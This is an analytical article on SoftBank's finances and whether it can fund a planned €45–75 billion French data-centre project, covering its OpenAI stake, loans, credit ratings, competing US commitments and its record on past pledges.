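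SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion in September, about a fifth of its holdings. It had paid $54.6 billion for the shares. The $45 billion gain is unrealised, and because OpenAI is not listed, SoftBank could not quickly sell a large part of the stake at that price.

SoftBank Group's policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in a crisis. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, told analysts on a results call that it also keeps enough cash to cover at least two years of bond repayments. Much of the €27 billion is therefore not available for data centres.

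### Loans and asset sales

Most of SoftBank's new money in 2026 went to OpenAI. SoftBank promised the company a further $30 billion in February and paid it in three equal instalments, in April, July and October. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that a short-term bridge loan covered the whole July payment.

SoftBank repaid the bridge loan by mid-September, partly with other borrowing. It took out an $11.9 billion term loan and borrowed another $5 billion against its Arm shares. It also raised $7.35 billion through a forward sale of all its Intel shares, in which the seller receives cash upfront and settles later. It had already sold its entire Nvidia stake for $5.83 billion in October 2025 (Jiji Press, *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit*, 2025).

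SoftBank raised $56.5 billion between July and September, its highest total for any quarter, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Its financing costs that quarter more than doubled to ¥462 billion, about €2.5 billion.

In May, Berthelot reported that SoftBank had scaled back a planned $10 billion loan backed by its OpenAI stake, possibly to $6 billion, because some creditors hesitated to accept the shares as security. But in August SoftBank borrowed $10 billion using OpenAI shares.

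Such loans may make the loan-to-value ratio look lower than it is. JCR expects SoftBank to control the ratio partly through "asset finance", or loans tied to particular assets. If the lender can claim only those assets, a company can subtract the loan from the assets' value instead of counting it as its own debt. SoftBank has borrowed about $25 billion against Arm and $10 billion against OpenAI. If its net debt excludes both loans, including them would raise the September ratio to about 22%.

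### Credit ratings

The rating agencies disagree about how safe SoftBank's debt is. S&P's rating is BB+, one step below the investment grade that many cautious lenders require. Moody's raised its rating to Ba2, one step below S&P's, in September 2025. JCR's rating is A, well within investment grade.

S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank to negative in March 2026 because of the extra $30 billion for OpenAI. It warned that SoftBank might take longer than expected to restore the quality and liquidity of its portfolio, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026). Insuring SoftBank's debt against default then cost about 3.55% of the insured amount a year, more than for any other Japanese company.

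S&P restored SoftBank's stable outlook on 16 July, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). The rise in the value of SoftBank's holdings is a likely reason, since its loan-to-value ratio had fallen to 13% two weeks earlier. If so, the better outlook depended on share prices that have since fallen.

JCR kept its negative outlook in April, citing the growing weight of unlisted AI shares, which made SoftBank's net assets more volatile. It thought the ratio might come close to 25%. On 5 June, six days after the French announcement, JCR (2026) wrote that nothing since April had affected SoftBank's creditworthiness. JCR therefore probably did not expect SoftBank to pay the full €45 billion from its own resources, though the statement may have been routine wording.

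Moody's upgraded SoftBank in 2025 because of lower debt and progress with asset sales, according to Investing.com's *SoftBank Group upgraded to Ba2 by Moody’s, outlook stable* (2025). It reviewed the rating again in August 2026. SoftBank rejected the agency's opinion in its *Comment on Moody’s Release Related to Unsolicited Ratings* (2026), because SoftBank stopped requesting Moody's ratings in 2020 and has given the agency no information since. This limits what Moody's knows about the company. JCR has a different limitation, because the companies it rates normally pay its fees.

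### Competing commitments

SoftBank announced its French plan after two much larger American ones.

| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares | Latest part in February 2026 | $64.6 billion in total | Paid in full; stake of about 13% |
| Stargate, US | January 2025 | $500 billion, shared with partners | SoftBank's final share unclear |
| Ohio, 10 GW | March 2026 | Up to $500 billion, with about $33 billion of gas-fired power | Equipment contracts signed; financing for the whole project unclear |
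| France, 5 GW | May 2026 | Up to €75 billion, initially €45 billion | No financing announced |

The two American programmes could cost $1 trillion together. If investors put up 20% of that and borrowed the rest, they would need $200 billion, more than half of SoftBank's net assets. Partners would provide some of it, but even if SoftBank provided only half, its share would be about ten times what it would need for France on the same terms.

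Ohio is the more serious competitor because it is at a similar stage and needs the same scarce equipment. SoftBank has also spent heavily on power equipment for its American sites. If money or transformers run short, the French sites could easily be delayed.

### How developers finance data centres

A developer rarely pays for a large data centre from its own cash. It usually sets up a separate project company for each site, and that company's owners put in part of the cost as equity, which takes the first losses if the project fails.

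The project company then signs a long lease with a tenant, ideally before the main construction begins. Banks and bond investors lend most of the remaining money, with the building and the rent as security. They can usually claim only what the project company owns, so they care more about the tenant's finances than about the developer's. For a developer rated below investment grade, a creditworthy tenant can make borrowing much cheaper.

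The tenant often buys the chips, with its own money or a separate loan. Chips lose value much faster than a building, so lenders want loans for them repaid sooner. Once a site is earning rent, the owners can replace the construction loan with a cheaper one, or sell part of the site and use the proceeds for the next one.

In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture for a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta 20%, and Meta rents the campus from the venture.

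A developer's riskiest spending comes before it has permits and a tenant. By September 2026, SoftBank had paid $9.5 billion for power equipment for its American data centres. It then changed its purchasing plans, losing $2.85 billion in unrecoverable advance payments and another $0.88 billion on changing or settling contracts. These losses and financing costs contributed to a net loss of $7 billion, SoftBank's first quarterly loss in nearly two years, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026).

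Goto said competition for equipment had led the company to buy before settling the specifications. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion through discounts on future purchases. 凤凰网 linked part of the loss to the Ohio project, but 日本時事新聞 reported that SoftBank had described the loss as unrelated to the project in its presentation.

SoftBank could make the same mistake in France, where it wants to open its first sites in 2028 and would have to order some equipment early. Waiting for every permit would protect its money but could delay the openings.

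### An illustration for the first phase

The example below assumes that owners provide 20% of the €45 billion and borrow the rest for 15 years at 6%. It is an illustration, not an estimate of SoftBank's actual terms.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owners' equity (20%) | €9 billion, or €1.8 billion a year over five years |
| Loans (80%) | €36 billion |
| Yearly loan payments once the sites are open | about €3.7 billion |
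| Yearly rent, if lenders want a 30% margin | about €4.8 billion |

On these terms, SoftBank could afford the equity. Over five years it would pay slightly more than it paid OpenAI in one instalment in 2026, and partners such as Sesterce would cover part of the equity.

The October payment to OpenAI would have raised SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio to just under 18%, if nothing else had changed. If SoftBank borrowed the €9 billion, the ratio would rise to between 19% and 20%, with the data centres valued at cost. If SoftBank itself borrowed the full €45 billion, the ratio would rise to about 26%, above the company's normal limit.

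The rent is harder, because tenants would have to commit nearly €5 billion a year, not counting electricity or chips. That is more than a quarter of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which JCR put at over $20 billion in April. OpenAI's revenue has presumably grown since, but JCR found that it did not yet cover the company's costs. Lenders might therefore want several tenants, or a guarantee from a financially stronger company.

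Without a tenant, lenders might ask the owners to provide a much larger share of the money. At 40%, it would be €18 billion. If the chips were bought too, the fully equipped first phase could cost €103 billion to €134 billion. A 20% share would then be €21 billion to €27 billion, which SoftBank would have much more trouble raising alongside its American projects.

### What became of earlier pledges

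SoftBank has paid for shares more reliably than it has built infrastructure.

| Pledge | Promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power in India, 2015 | About $20 billion for 20 GW, with two partners | Business sold in 2021 with about 5 GW, much of it unfinished, at a value of $3.5 billion |
| Investment in the US, 2016 | $50 billion and 50,000 jobs | Large investments in American companies, but no clear count of the jobs |
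| Solar power in Saudi Arabia, 2018 | $200 billion for 200 GW by 2030 | The full programme did not go ahead |
| OpenAI shares, February 2026 | $30 billion | Paid in full by 1 October 2026 |

In India, SoftBank and its partners reached about a quarter of the promised capacity, even counting unfinished plants. The $3.5 billion valuation, which included debt, was less than a fifth of the original sum, though it is only a rough measure of what they spent.

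The 2016 American pledge is harder to judge. Much of SoftBank's investment came through its Vision Fund, which had raised nearly half its money from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Vision Fund bought stakes in companies such as WeWork, an office-rental business that went bankrupt in 2023. Buying shares in a company does not necessarily create jobs, so even a full count of the money would not show whether SoftBank had kept its promise.

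The French plan resembles the solar projects more than the OpenAI investment. SoftBank could complete that investment by making three payments, whereas solar plants and data centres also depend on customers and permits, such as a building permit at Loon-Plage.

Still, France is a better prospect than Saudi Arabia was. The first phase is much smaller and includes three identified sites, one of which is in the grid operator's fast-track procedure. SoftBank also has more experience of large energy and data-centre projects than it had in 2018.

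### Reasons for confidence and for doubt

SoftBank has finished paying for the OpenAI shares it promised to buy, which removes its largest known cash commitment of 2026. It may want to buy more, but Goto declined to discuss OpenAI's next funding round. 凤凰网 reported that the round would value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. At that price, a 13% stake would be worth about $160 billion before any dilution. SoftBank's September valuation of its stake, plus the shares it bought in October, comes to about $110 billion.

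SoftBank is also gaining access to other investors' money. On 30 September it bought DigitalBridge, an American manager of data-centre and telecoms investments, for $3.1 billion. DigitalBridge's clients could co-invest in France, although SoftBank does not appear to have announced any such plan. Nvidia has promised $3 billion to SB Energy, SoftBank's development partner for the French sites, and SB Energy plans to list on the stock market.

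But many of these funding sources depend on the AI boom. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026) reported that analysts were already worried about SoftBank's rising debt before its August results. On 25 November its shares fell 15% to their lowest since July 2025, after a fall in Arm's shares and a weak stock-market debut by Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026).

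A longer fall would affect SoftBank and its potential tenants at the same time. Lenders could demand more security for the Arm loan, OpenAI shares would be harder to borrow against, and AI companies would hesitate to sign 15-year leases. After the October payment, the value of SoftBank's holdings would have to fall by about 29% for the loan-to-value ratio to reach 25%. It fell by 14% between June and September.

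SoftBank is more likely to delay or shrink its French project than to become suddenly unable to pay for it. It can finance the sites one at a time. On the terms in the illustration, Bosquel would need about €2.9 billion of equity, part of it from Sesterce. If SoftBank found a tenant, it could start at Bosquel even in a difficult market and leave Loon-Plage until borrowing was easier.
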